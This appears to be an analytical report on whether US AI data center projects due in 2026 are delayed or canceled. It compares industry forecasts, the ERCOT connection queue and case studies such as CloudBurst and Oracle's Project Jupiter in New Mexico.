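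The 34% is an average of two very different groups. About 497 GW of the pipeline existed only as announcements, and Bernstein expected about a quarter of it, or some 124 GW, to go ahead. The other 75 GW that Bernstein considered credible was already under construction. Only 89 GW of the pipeline was past the announcement stage, so Bernstein accepted about 84% of that group.

They also expected the credible projects to take five to ten years. Spread evenly, 199 GW is about 20 GW a year over ten years, or about 40 GW a year over five. Goldman counted 8.5 GW of new US capacity in 2025. Construction could therefore run at two to nearly five times the 2025 rate even if Bernstein is right to reject two thirds of the pipeline.

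The credible share of the pipeline rose only from 33% to 34% between July and October, while the pipeline grew from 411 GW to 586 GW. 观察者网 treats the steady share as a sign that phantom projects have become an industry habit, though credible capacity grew from about 136 GW to 199 GW in those three months. The share could also have held steady because of the method, if the model removes a similar fraction of whatever enters it.

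In July Bernstein also estimated that 35–40% of announced capacity worldwide was at risk of delay or cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. That would leave 60–65% safe, whereas the North American model rejected about two thirds that month. The two results may be consistent, since the regions and questions differ, but "about 35%" is the share at risk in the worldwide estimate and the share not rejected in the North American model.

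Other analysts' totals are far from Bernstein's. Hertz-Shargel, an analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026) in March, put the pipeline at 241 GW at the end of 2025, with only a third of projects under active development. If a third of capacity was also under active development, that would be about 80 GW, well under half of Bernstein's 199 GW. In November Barclays counted about 300 GW of "high-probability" planned projects, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *中期选举后美数据中心恐遭叫停* (2026). The same article reports Goldman's view that state moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US capacity, which is a measure of political exposure rather than of how many projects are late.

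A share of the whole pipeline also depends heavily on duplicate applications. If a developer wants one 500 MW campus and applies in four places, the pipeline grows by 2 GW. When the developer builds one campus and abandons the other three applications, 75% of that capacity disappears, even though the developer has built everything it wanted.

Such a share also cannot be applied to a single year. Goldman's May forecast of 13.6 GW for 2026 is about 2% of Bernstein's 586 GW pipeline. Whether the 2026 projects all open on time or all fail would change the share of the pipeline that gets built by no more than two or three percentage points.

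### How far the estimates confirm one another

Much of the apparent agreement arises because some estimates are shares of success and others are shares of failure. The table shows them all as shares of failure.

| Estimate in 2026 | What was counted | Share | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 30–50% | Not open by the end of the year |
| SynMax, April | US projects due in 2026 | Nearly 40% | At risk of finishing over three months late |
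| Ansar and colleagues, April | Announced capacity in several regions | 50–65% | Not operating on the original timeline |
| Goldman Sachs, May | US capacity due within a year | About 40% | Not open on time |
| Jefferies, June | 24 GW due in 2026 | 50% | Not yet under construction |
| Bernstein, October | 586 GW in North America, any year | 66% | Not credible |

The shares now range from 30% to 66%, and they measure different things. The totals matter just as much. Jefferies' 12 GW under construction equals everything Sightline had listed for the US in 2026. Jefferies' 2025 figure is very close to Goldman's, which suggests that Jefferies was also counting the US. If so, half of Jefferies' total could open and match Sightline's entire total.

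SynMax and Goldman have the most similar forecasts. They used different databases, and both expected about 40% of near-term projects or capacity to be late. Their sources overlap, though, because SynMax and Aterio both use satellite images, permits and company statements. The historical records are even closer to each other. In Goldman's data, 28% of data centers missed their dates, and in Sightline's count for 2025, 26% of capacity slipped. These figures deserve more weight than the forecasts because they record what happened. They are good evidence that more than a quarter of near-term openings were already late before 2026, and the forecasts make about 40% a reasonable expectation for 2026. That is a serious rate of delay, but it is lower than "nearly half" and includes projects only a few months late.

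Sources that agree on the share of capacity that will be late disagree about the cause. In May, Goldman's researchers named supply chain and labor shortages as the most common reasons for delay. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites another Goldman report, published five months later, that counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed since January and linked 76 of them to local opposition. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* reports that RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company, counted at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Public fights over permits are easier to find than missing switchgear, so counts like these probably overstate the share of delays caused by opposition.

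SynMax, Sightline and SemiAnalysis sell the project data they publicize. SynMax's June post ends with an invitation to request its list of delays by company. These firms gain attention by showing that official dates are wrong, although they would lose customers if their own dates proved worse. The banks have different interests. Goldman's investment banking business in digital infrastructure, for example, gives it a stake in projects going ahead.

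SynMax's headline estimate, that delays will cost listed companies more than $3 billion by the end of 2027, is also smaller than it sounds. The firm assumes that a hyperscaler earns $3.5 million per megawatt per quarter, so $3 billion is the revenue from about 860 MW over one quarter. Landlords earn less per megawatt and would need more delayed capacity to lose as much, and early projects may offset some late ones. Still, a large share of projects could be late with only a modest loss of revenue if most of the delays are short.

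Above all, these forecasters share a reliance on what developers announce. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that most pipeline estimates rest on press releases, property filings and letters of intent that aren't binding. One of their examples is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. They found no news since the announcement and no physical progress in satellite images. A forecaster who accepts the 2026 date will record 300 MW of delay, and a second forecaster using the same announcement will appear to confirm the first forecast.

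## The view that projects really due in 2026 are on schedule

Knuhtsen and colleagues leave announcements like Data City out of their 2026 forecast. They argue that projects with a serious chance of opening that year are mostly on schedule. In their view, Sightline's list had too few of these projects and too many speculative ones, and both errors would overstate the share of projects that are late.

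### Construction that Sightline may have missed

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used a model that recognizes construction in satellite images. They found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, while Sightline had found only about 5 GW under construction in total. The SemiAnalysis figure excludes the other hyperscalers and everything developers were building to lease.

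This comparison is weaker than it looks because Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due to open in 2026, while Knuhtsen and colleagues did not limit their figure to that year. A campus that broke ground in spring 2026 and will open in late 2027 would count towards their total but not Sightline's. Totals that include every completion date are far larger. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* gives 58 GW for the US in November.

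There are better reasons to think Sightline's list was incomplete. It included only data centers announced since January 2024. If a large project can take four years from buying the land to opening, many sites opening in 2026 began in 2022 or 2023. The list would omit any that their owners announced at the time, and those projects have had the longest to obtain permits and equipment. Jefferies' total for 2026, if it refers to the US, is also double Sightline's.

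Projects missing from the US list could change the late share a lot. Suppose half of the 12 GW on the list, or 6 GW, is late. If the list omits another 12 GW and only a tenth of that is late, then 7.2 GW of the 24 GW total is late, and the share falls from 50% to 30%.

### Projects that could not have opened in 2026

Knuhtsen and colleagues' second argument is that nearly all the capacity flagged as late was at the announced stage and was never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis places such projects in 2028 or later in its own model. This argument doesn't depend on how much Sightline missed.

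They consider a project much more likely to go ahead once it has at least two of land, power and permits, and preferably all three. Land can mean a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement. Power means a grid connection or on-site generation that the developer has procured. Permits include air permits if the site will burn gas. They also look for orders of equipment with long lead times, since those orders require deposits.

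Data City's developer had a website with little more than a contact button. APR Energy, a power company, announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase in early 2026. It was still looking for a data center developer and a hyperscaler, so it had less than a year to find these partners and then do work that normally takes several years. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no later news of the project.

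A forecaster can also report false delays for a real project by recording the wrong size. The Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas, is planned at 1.2 GW, but its developer promised only 50 MW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say some public estimates put all 1.2 GW in 2026. They expect the first 50 MW to be late, but anyone using those estimates would wrongly count the other 1,150 MW as delayed too.

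The test identifies empty announcements better than it predicts opening dates. A project with land and permits but no power passes because it meets two of the three criteria, even though it can't operate yet.

This view also supports much of Sightline's forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that, in Sightline's data, about 7 GW of the 12 GW due in the US was not yet under construction. If almost none of that could open in 2026, Sightline was right to expect a large shortfall, and its 30–50% estimate was too low for the US. Sightline and SemiAnalysis mainly disagree about whether to call the shortfall a delay. An investor who trusted the developers' dates would have overestimated 2026 capacity by several gigawatts, while one who used SemiAnalysis's dates might not have noticed a shortfall. The firms also roughly agree on who is late. Wang told Latitude Media in February that delays seemed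 most pronounced among smaller and newer companies.

### Speculative requests in Texas

Knuhtsen and colleagues use Texas to show how large a speculative pipeline can become. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a queue of large customers seeking a connection. Latitude Media reported that the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW by November 2025. ERCOT's chief executive told state senators on 1 April that the queue had reached about 410 GW (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*), and ERCOT (2026) reported 474 GW for June.

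| Date | Capacity requested | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 226 GW | About 77% |
| April 2026 | 410 GW | About 87% |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | About 90% |

The Texas grid's record demand was about 85.5 GW, in August 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so the April queue was nearly five times the record. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's reports, shows about 9 GW with approval to energize in March and only 3.9 GW operating. The operating capacity was less than 1% of the capacity requested, though many of the requests are for connections later in the decade.

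Texas tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) explains that the law requires customers that want more than 75 MW to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also accept that the grid operator can cut off their power in an emergency.

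Applicants also pay at least $100,000 for a study. That is $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus, which would hardly deter a developer that can afford the land. The financial security that the state's utility regulator has proposed could be a larger cost. Compute Law Blog puts it at $50,000 per megawatt, so a developer would have to post $50 million for the same campus, and applying at four sites would tie up $200 million.

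Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings began to slow once the law introduced these requirements. Compute Heat Rate's *Texas AI Buildout* points out that the queue still got bigger. Its growth did slow, from roughly 40 GW a month between November and April to perhaps 20 to 30 GW a month from then until June, which fits the SemiAnalysis account. Parts of the law were not yet in place in November, when the regulator's staff were still asking for comments on a standard connection contract, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

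Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of Texas demand as "phantom". Subtracting that from the April queue leaves 99 GW. In September, ERCOT excluded a similar amount, 302 GW, from Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers, but it kept 194 GW, about twice that remainder. Exclusion from one study also doesn't prove that a project is fake. ERCOT has since been auditing the projects, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of those in the audit have responded. The audit's findings are due by 10 December.

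The Texas queue makes SemiAnalysis's second argument more plausible, but it can't show how much of Sightline's list was speculative. Sightline counted public announcements with opening dates, while ERCOT counts requests for power, many of them for projects the applicants have never announced.

### A forecast that barely moved

SemiAnalysis's main evidence about 2026 itself is that its forecast has been stable. Over the six months before the June article, its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for the North American sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. If half of the capacity in the model had slipped by a year during that time, both forecasts should have moved much more.

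These percentages may understate the changes to capacity due in 2026. A forecast for the end of a year usually covers all the capacity in place by then, including data centers that opened long before. Goldman's forecasts before October implied about 59 GW of US capacity at the end of 2026, with 13.6 GW of it new that year. A 5% cut to the total would be about 3 GW, or more than a fifth of the new capacity. A 1% cut would be about 0.6 GW, or 4% of the new capacity. The result for hyperscalers' own sites is therefore reassuring whether the percentage refers to total or new capacity, but the result for leased sites could be compatible with substantial delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues also report only the net change, so early openings could have offset late ones.

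A stable forecast also doesn't show that data centers will be delivered on time. It could have changed little between December and June because the forecaster allowed for delays correctly, or because the forecaster was slow to notice them. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that they "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June, with half the year left, they could know only that their number matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

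Outsiders can't settle the question by checking individual sites, because the model is private. SemiAnalysis sells access to it and says it covers more than 5,000 facilities. The June article partly advertises the model and repeatedly invites readers to subscribe. The forecast could still be right, and customers who use it to make large investments have good reason to complain about bad dates. But without a public list of the projects that SemiAnalysis considered really due in 2026, outsiders can't tell whether it later moved a late project into the speculative group.

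The article is also unfair to the forecasters it criticizes. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the estimates behind the "half" claim as "vibe-coded", meaning compiled by an AI tool without much checking. They don't show that Sightline, which uses analysts as well as software, worked this way.

SemiAnalysis itself lists serious delays at sites for Nebius in New Jersey, CoreWeave in Texas and Oracle in New Mexico. All three sites had a tenant, and work on the first two was well advanced. SemiAnalysis says it caught such problems early, which counts in favor of its model. But the delays are also a reason to doubt that a real project with a customer will open when its developer says it will. "On schedule" in the June article must mean on SemiAnalysis's schedule, which already includes some of the delays.

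### Replies from OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy

The companies behind some of the largest sites said they were meeting their own dates. In April, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report likely delays at OpenAI's Texas sites. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all denied the delays, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule" and would speed up. Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was moving forward on time. SB Energy said its site in Milam County was on pace to be among the fastest of its kind ever delivered.

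SynMax's images make these replies hard to accept if "on schedule" refers to whole campuses. The Shackelford County site was to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW, due in the second half of 2026. By early April, builders had cleared six plots, but only one showed signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Its images also showed one building under construction at the 1.2 GW Milam County site. The replies that Tom's Hardware quotes contain no dates or megawatts, so the companies could have meant the first building at each site or unpublished contract dates.

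Knuhtsen and colleagues also disagree with Oracle about its New Mexico campus, another Stargate site. They flagged a delay there in March, before Oracle said that everything it was developing for OpenAI was on time. In June, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast to 2029.

Abilene is a better example for the companies. According to Kern, Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings there had been delivered. OpenAI may have since become less confident about 2027. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom* reports that on the morning after the November elections, OpenAI's senior leaders discussed whether to reset expectations for 2027 capacity. They were reacting to wins by candidates who had promised to slow or pause construction, so the discussion was not an admission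 that the April reply was wrong.

### Forecasts since June

Currence, formerly Sightline, does not appear to have responded publicly to SemiAnalysis, and Patrizio's July article still cited Currence's February figures.

SemiAnalysis first became more optimistic. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had recently cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW and called it too aggressive. *Datacenters 2027* was more cautious than the June article about whether projects were on schedule. It acknowledged a shortage of workers, late suppliers and trouble raising money, and said that "many" of the giant sites were on time.

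On 1 November, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) described 2027 as largely locked in, with roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in its top 20 states already under construction. Work had not begun on the other 8.5 GW or so, two months before the year started. Sightline's typical build time is 12 to 18 months, so those sites had to start almost immediately and finish quickly to open in 2027. Some of this capacity therefore looks doubtful for the same reason that SemiAnalysis had rejected much of Sightline's list.

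SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts for AI chips less than two weeks later. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the estimates for 2026 hardly changed, but these covered chips and their power demand, so they don't confirm that the buildings were on time. SemiAnalysis also pushed back its forecast for 5.8 GW of US data center capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and attributed the delay to the elections. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that tighter financing, particularly for projects without a hyperscaler behind them, was a bigger reason for the lower chip forecast.

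The June forecast also came before ERCOT's 3 August pause on approvals to energize Texas data centers of 75 MW or more. The National Law Review found no public notice lifting the pause by 28 November. A Texas project that lacked this approval could miss 2026 even if it had land, permits, equipment and a finished building.

The best evidence that serious projects are delayed too comes from the research firm Rystad Energy. Its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) cuts the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 to the 121 GW that the firm expects, which removes most speculative projects. Even so, Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the remaining capacity for 2027–28 past its planned year. Builders will be attempting much more at once in those years, so the share for 2026 could be lower. But the forecast covers projects that have already passed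 the kind of filter SemiAnalysis recommends, so it still counts against the view that such projects are on schedule.

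## What counts as planned, under construction, delayed or canceled

The forecasters who disagree about how much capacity is late also disagree about how much is under construction. Published totals range from about 5 GW in Sightline's February outlook to 66 GW in JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026). JLL's figure covers North America in the middle of the year. In November, Cleanview (2026), which sells data on individual projects, put the total for the US alone at 58 GW.

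Other totals fall in between. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gave BloombergNEF's count of 23.1 GW worldwide at the end of September 2025. The property firm CBRE found just under 6 GW in its main North American markets three months later. A dash in the table means the total was published without a definition.

| Source | Date | Total | What it covers | Smallest project | Kind of power | What starts the clock |
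|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sightline | February 2026 | 5 GW | Worldwide, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 | Over 50 MW | – | Visible construction |
| CBRE | End of 2025 | 5.99 GW | Eight main North American markets, space for lease | – | – | – |
| Jefferies | June 2026 | 12 GW | Due in 2026, probably US only | – | – | – |
| Arnold, BloombergNEF | September 2025 | 23.1 GW | Worldwide | – | IT | Entry into a "construction phase" |
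| Cleanview | November 2026 | 58 GW | US, building by building | – | – | Foundation and steel |
| Steele, JLL | Mid-2026 | 66 GW | North America, leased and hyperscaler-owned | – | – | – |

The average site in BloombergNEF's count is about 28 MW, so its total must include many projects too small for Sightline's list. Arnold says about three quarters of the capacity is in the US, but the US figure of 15.9 GW is 69% of the total. The Americas as a whole have 17 GW, which is closer to three quarters.

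### Why the totals differ

Sightline's total is so small mainly because it leaves out everything due after 2026. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026) put the total at 35 GW at the end of 2025, eight weeks before Sightline's outlook. Goldman Sachs later forecast that 13.6 GW would open in the US during 2026. If that was about right, about 21 GW of JLL's total would open in later years, which explains more than two thirds of the 30 GW gap between JLL and Sightline. The other 8 or 9 GW of the gap would open in 2026, but Sightline had not counted it as under construction. Some of those sites may have been too small for Sightline's list or announced before 2024. This split is rough because JLL's total includes Canada and Goldman's forecast doesn't.

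CBRE's total is small because it covers only eight established markets, such as Northern Virginia and Dallas, and only wholesale colocation, meaning space that developers lease in large blocks. JLL's total was similar in mid-2025, when its *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gave a construction pipeline of 8 GW. By the end of that year, JLL had added hyperscalers' own data centers and more than 40 markets, and its total was 35 GW.

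JLL's breakdown can be used to undo most of that change. At the end of 2025, nearly 60% of the 35 GW was for lease, and 36% was in what JLL calls mature markets. If the share for lease was the same in mature and newer markets, the mature markets had about 7.6 GW for lease under construction (35 × 0.6 × 0.36). CBRE's figure for the same date was 6.0 GW. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 8.7 GW, and CBRE (2026) reported 7.5 GW. The two firms therefore roughly agree on how much capacity for lease was under construction in mature markets, although their published totals for mid-2026 differ by a factor of almost nine.

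Construction can appear to rise or fall depending on which markets are counted. CBRE's total for capacity under construction fell by 6% during 2025, its first decline since 2020. But the financial data firm MSCI found that builders started more than 12 GW of US data centers that year, over twice as much as in 2024, excluding those that companies build for themselves. CBRE's markets gained about 2.5 GW of finished supply in 2025 while the amount under construction fell by about 0.4 GW, so builders there must have started only about 2 GW. More than four fifths of the construction in MSCI's figure was therefore outside CBRE's markets. CBRE says the pipelines in Abilene and Reno could outpace those in some of its main markets.

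The difference between IT and facility power matters much less. Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so BloombergNEF's 15.9 GW of US IT capacity would be roughly 21 GW of facility power. Cleanview compares its 58 GW with New York City's peak demand, which suggests it means facility power. If so, this difference explains about 5 GW of the 42 GW gap between the two US totals.

Growth explains much more of that gap. Cleanview found that the capacity under construction had doubled in a year, which implies about 29 GW in late 2025. Adjusting for both growth and the kind of power leaves around 8 GW unexplained. Late reporting could account for some of it. BloombergNEF recorded fewer starts in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, and Arnold suspected that news of some starts had not yet come in.

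Firms also differ on when construction starts. SynMax's *Advancement Tracked* treats cleared land as a sign that a project is much more likely to go ahead, while Cleanview waits for foundations and steel. Counting from the earlier step raises the total by roughly the rate of new construction multiplied by the time between the two steps. Cleanview recorded 38 GW of starts over twelve months, or about 3.2 GW a month. If clearing and grading take three months, a firm that counts from land clearing would have almost 10 GW more under construction. That is larger than the difference between Cleanview's and JLL's totals, although JLL doesn't say which step it uses.

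Counting by campus instead of by building can have a similar effect. At the Stargate campus in Michigan, Cleanview saw work start on one building in May, another in June and a third in October. A firm that counted the whole campus as under construction from May would have included the third building five months early.

The end of construction is just as hard to define. Cleanview's total of 58 GW under construction is close to the amount it recorded builders starting over the previous two years, about 19 GW in the first year and 38 GW in the second. If most buildings took 18 months or less, many of those started in the first year would already have left the total. Either large buildings take longer than that after the first foundations are laid, or Cleanview still counts them after part of the building has opened. Epoch AI handles this by recording the date of first power separately from the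 date a site reaches 1 GW, though the campus may not be complete even by the later date.

### A 50 MW promise on a 1.2 GW campus

A database can overstate the capacity planned for a year by counting a whole campus when only part of it is due. The developer of the CloudBurst campus near San Marcos, for example, has promised only 50 MW of an eventual 1.2 GW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that estimates putting the whole campus in 2026 are inconsistent with the company's own statements.

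The early statements were less clear. In February 2025, the pipeline company Energy Transfer (2025) announced that it had agreed to supply the site's generators with enough gas for about 1.2 GW. It said that if CloudBurst made a final investment decision with its customer that year, the facility would be operational in the third quarter of 2026. The announcement mentioned a first phase but didn't give its size, so someone entering the project into a database could easily have recorded 1,200 MW for 2026.

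By the time it broke ground in November 2025, CloudBurst had clarified the size and changed the date. w.media's *CloudBurst breaks ground on 1.2 GW AI data center in Texas* (2025) reported a first phase of 50 MW, due in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Public trackers record the project differently. Cleanview lists it as 1,200 MW, "planned", with an expected year of 2026. DC Byte separates the first phase from the eventual 1,200 MW. Data Center Map moved the campus to "under construction" at the groundbreaking, but five months later it changed the status of one part to "permitted". Depending on the record used, an analyst could count 1,200 MW, 50 MW or none of the campus's capacity as under construction.

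The same choice affects the share that is late. Suppose a list of 12 GW due in the US in 2026 includes CloudBurst at 1,200 MW, and 30% of the other 10.8 GW is late. If CloudBurst misses its date, 37% of the listed capacity is late. If CloudBurst is listed at 50 MW instead, the late share is just over 30%, so one wrong entry adds almost seven percentage points. The percentage of projects that are late would not change, because CloudBurst counts as one late project either way. Sightline has not published its project list, so outsiders can't tell whether its figures include errors like this.

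*706-Acre Data Center Development Approved Near San Antonio, Texas* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that a presentation to Guadalupe County in April showed three 400 MW phases, with the first complete by 2027, and that CloudBurst still expected the initial 50 MW in late 2026. *New Braunfels Edition* (Van Leeuwen, 2026) cites the county's tax agreement, which gives dates of March 2027 for the first building and December 2029 for the full campus. The first building may not be the 50 MW phase, because its construction was due to start in April 2026, five months after the groundbreaking.

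In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw no work on the shell for the 50 MW phase in satellite images. Community Impact's *Guadalupe County sued over data center development agreements* reports that a local coalition and residents sued the county's commissioners on 20 July to stop the campus project.

### When a project counts as delayed

Suppose CloudBurst's first 50 MW opens in the middle of March 2027. That would be five and a half months after the end of the third quarter of 2026, the original deadline, but only two and a half months after the end of the fourth, the revised one. SynMax allows three months of delay, so it would flag the project only if it used the original deadline. Sightline would count the 50 MW in its shortfall in either case, because the capacity would not open by the end of 2026.

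The delay rate for 2025 also depends on which target date is used. That year, 26% of projects were counted as late, and another 10% had quietly revised their target dates, according to Semafor. Measured against the original dates, the rate is 36%, which is within the range that Sightline forecast for 2026. Part of the expected deterioration could therefore come from comparing a broad measure of delay for 2026 with a narrow one for 2025.

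How late a site must be to count as delayed can matter even more. Suppose developers schedule the same amount of capacity for the end of each month of 2026, and every site opens four months late. Under SynMax's test, the late share would be 100%, because every site misses its date by more than three months. Only sites due from September to December would fail to open within the year, so the year-end shortfall would be a third of planned capacity. If every site were two months late instead, SynMax's share would be zero and the year-end shortfall would be a sixth.

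By the same arithmetic, a year-end shortfall of 30 to 50% could arise if every site opened about four to six months late and no developer canceled a project. If developers had scheduled more of the capacity for the last months of the year, a shorter delay would be enough. Sightline's forecast can therefore be right even if nearly all of the capacity opens by the middle of 2027, a much better outcome than a reader would probably imagine on hearing that half of all data centers are "delayed or canceled."

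Partial openings also make delays hard to count. The developer building Nebius's New Jersey campus promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that about 25 MW was running by then. About three quarters of the capacity was therefore late, but a count of projects could list the site as late or on time, depending on whether the first 25 MW counts as an opening. Missing the deadline isn't evidence of slow construction, because the promise was unrealistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate 10 to 11 months for the first 50 MW, which is fast for the industry, but the developer had targeted four.

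A fair test of Bloomberg's claim would start from the capacity that developers were promising for 2026 when the feature appeared on 1 April. That capacity would count as delayed if it couldn't run computers by 31 December. This test wouldn't count delays from before April, but it matches what a reader of the feature would have expected.

The list would also have to stay fixed after April. Suppose it contains 12 GW and 4 GW misses the deadline, so a third is late. If developers had announced during the summer that 3 GW of the late capacity was moving to 2027, and the analyst had removed it from the list, 9 GW would still be due in 2026. Only 1 GW of that would miss the deadline, so the late share would appear to be 11%.

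### When a project counts as canceled

Cancellation can be hard to define because a developer can give up a site, a design or a customer without giving up the data center. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a clear case in July, when Diode Ventures ended its work on a site in Henderson County, Texas, that had not gone beyond preliminary planning. It makes sense to count this as a canceled project but not as lost US capacity for 2026, since a data center at that stage had almost no chance of opening within months.

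Knuhtsen and colleagues say many withdrawals are tactical. Developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection. They then move to a friendlier county or submit a modified design. If a developer withdraws a 1,000 MW proposal and refiles it in the next county at 800 MW, a count of abandoned sites would show 1,000 MW canceled, while a count that follows the developer would show a reduction of 200 MW. On a list of 12 GW, those amounts are 8% and less than 2% of the total. An analyst could also mistake the second proposal for new growth and count the same data center as both a cancellation and an announcement.

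Permit records can mislead in the same way. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines at its New Mexico campus and applied to use fuel cells instead. Anyone who counted the withdrawal as a cancellation would have dropped the whole campus from the pipeline while Oracle was still trying to build it.

If one company gives up a building and another takes it, an analyst tracking the first company can reasonably record a cancellation, but one tracking US capacity should record a delay at most. At Abilene, for example, the 450 MW building that Crusoe started in October is for Microsoft rather than OpenAI and Oracle, according to Cleanview.

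For a claim about US data centers, capacity should count as canceled only if the developer has abandoned it and no one has taken over the site or moved the project elsewhere in the country. Counts made within the year can overstate cancellations, because a replacement may not appear for months, or understate them, because unannounced cancellations are still counted as delays. This uncertainty is a good reason to report delays and cancellations separately.

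## Why five named projects slipped

Unlike a national percentage, a project's records can show what held it up. News reports have described five projects as late or canceled: Project Jupiter in New Mexico, two Texas sites planned for OpenAI, a Nebius campus in New Jersey and a Core Scientific site in Denton, Texas. Permit letters, pipeline filings, satellite images and company statements make it possible to compare the original promises with what happened, and to judge how much of the trouble came from electrical equipment.

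### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus in Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, that Oracle will rent and equip for OpenAI. OpenAI named the county as a Stargate location in September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the four large buildings will need 2.2 GW of facility power. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, construction was publicly scheduled to start in the last quarter of 2025 and operations a year later. The campus depends entirely on gas-fueled generation at the site, but when construction began it had neither the air permit nor the pipeline that its power plants needed.

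The developers applied for two separate plants, East and West, and asked for nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 for West. A plant counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review at 250 tons, about 60 pounds above West's requested limit. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environment Department replied that East was capable of emitting up to 521 tons a year and West up to 388, and that limits so close to the threshold would not be enforceable.

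The developers had not secured their turbines either. Their application for West listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase", and new turbines could take years to arrive. A shortage of generating equipment might eventually have delayed Jupiter, but the permit decision delayed it first. On 23 March 2026 the department moved that decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the developers' plans to change their applications.

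On 27 April Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that the new plant would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far below the threshold. But fuel cells need gas too, and by then the pipeline also had problems.

*Texas energy company seeks federal approval for pipeline through New Mexico* (2026), from the New Mexico public radio station KANW, describes a 17-mile pipeline from El Paso that Energy Transfer wanted to start building on 15 April and finish by 15 August. On 20 March, the State Land Office refused permission for the little over half a mile that crossed state trust land.

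Energy Transfer had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, for expedited approval. On 13 April, FERC's staff objected because the application lacked confirmation from the state's historic preservation office that the route would not affect historic sites. KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026) reports that the company had 30 days to resolve the objection or lose the option of expedited approval. The preservation office received the review request only on 14 April and also had 30 days, so it could have met its own deadline and still replied a day too late for FERC.

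Another federal agency, the Bureau of Land Management, moved much faster. In early May it approved 16 miles of the route after cutting a year-long environmental review to 14 days, according to KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026). The approval did not help with the missing document or the half mile of state land. Oracle and the pipeline company asked FERC for more time, but the 30 days ran out on 13 May. Two days later FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. The pipeline company later said in sworn filings that no viable alternative existed.

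*NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D’Ammassa, 2026) reports that the state's land commissioner refused the crossing again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would earn. In August, Energy Transfer moved the pipeline's expected start from that month to February 2027. KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reports Oracle's response that Jupiter "remains on schedule". In October, the state's attorney general challenged FERC's environmental assessment because it left out the data center's emissions. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (Bowling, 2026) quotes the attorney general's argument that the pipeline has no reason to exist other than to serve the data center.

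Oracle had meanwhile begun to protect itself against a delay. On 24 September Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that the notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the campus missed a target date in 2028, and that Oracle was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle again said that the project was on schedule.

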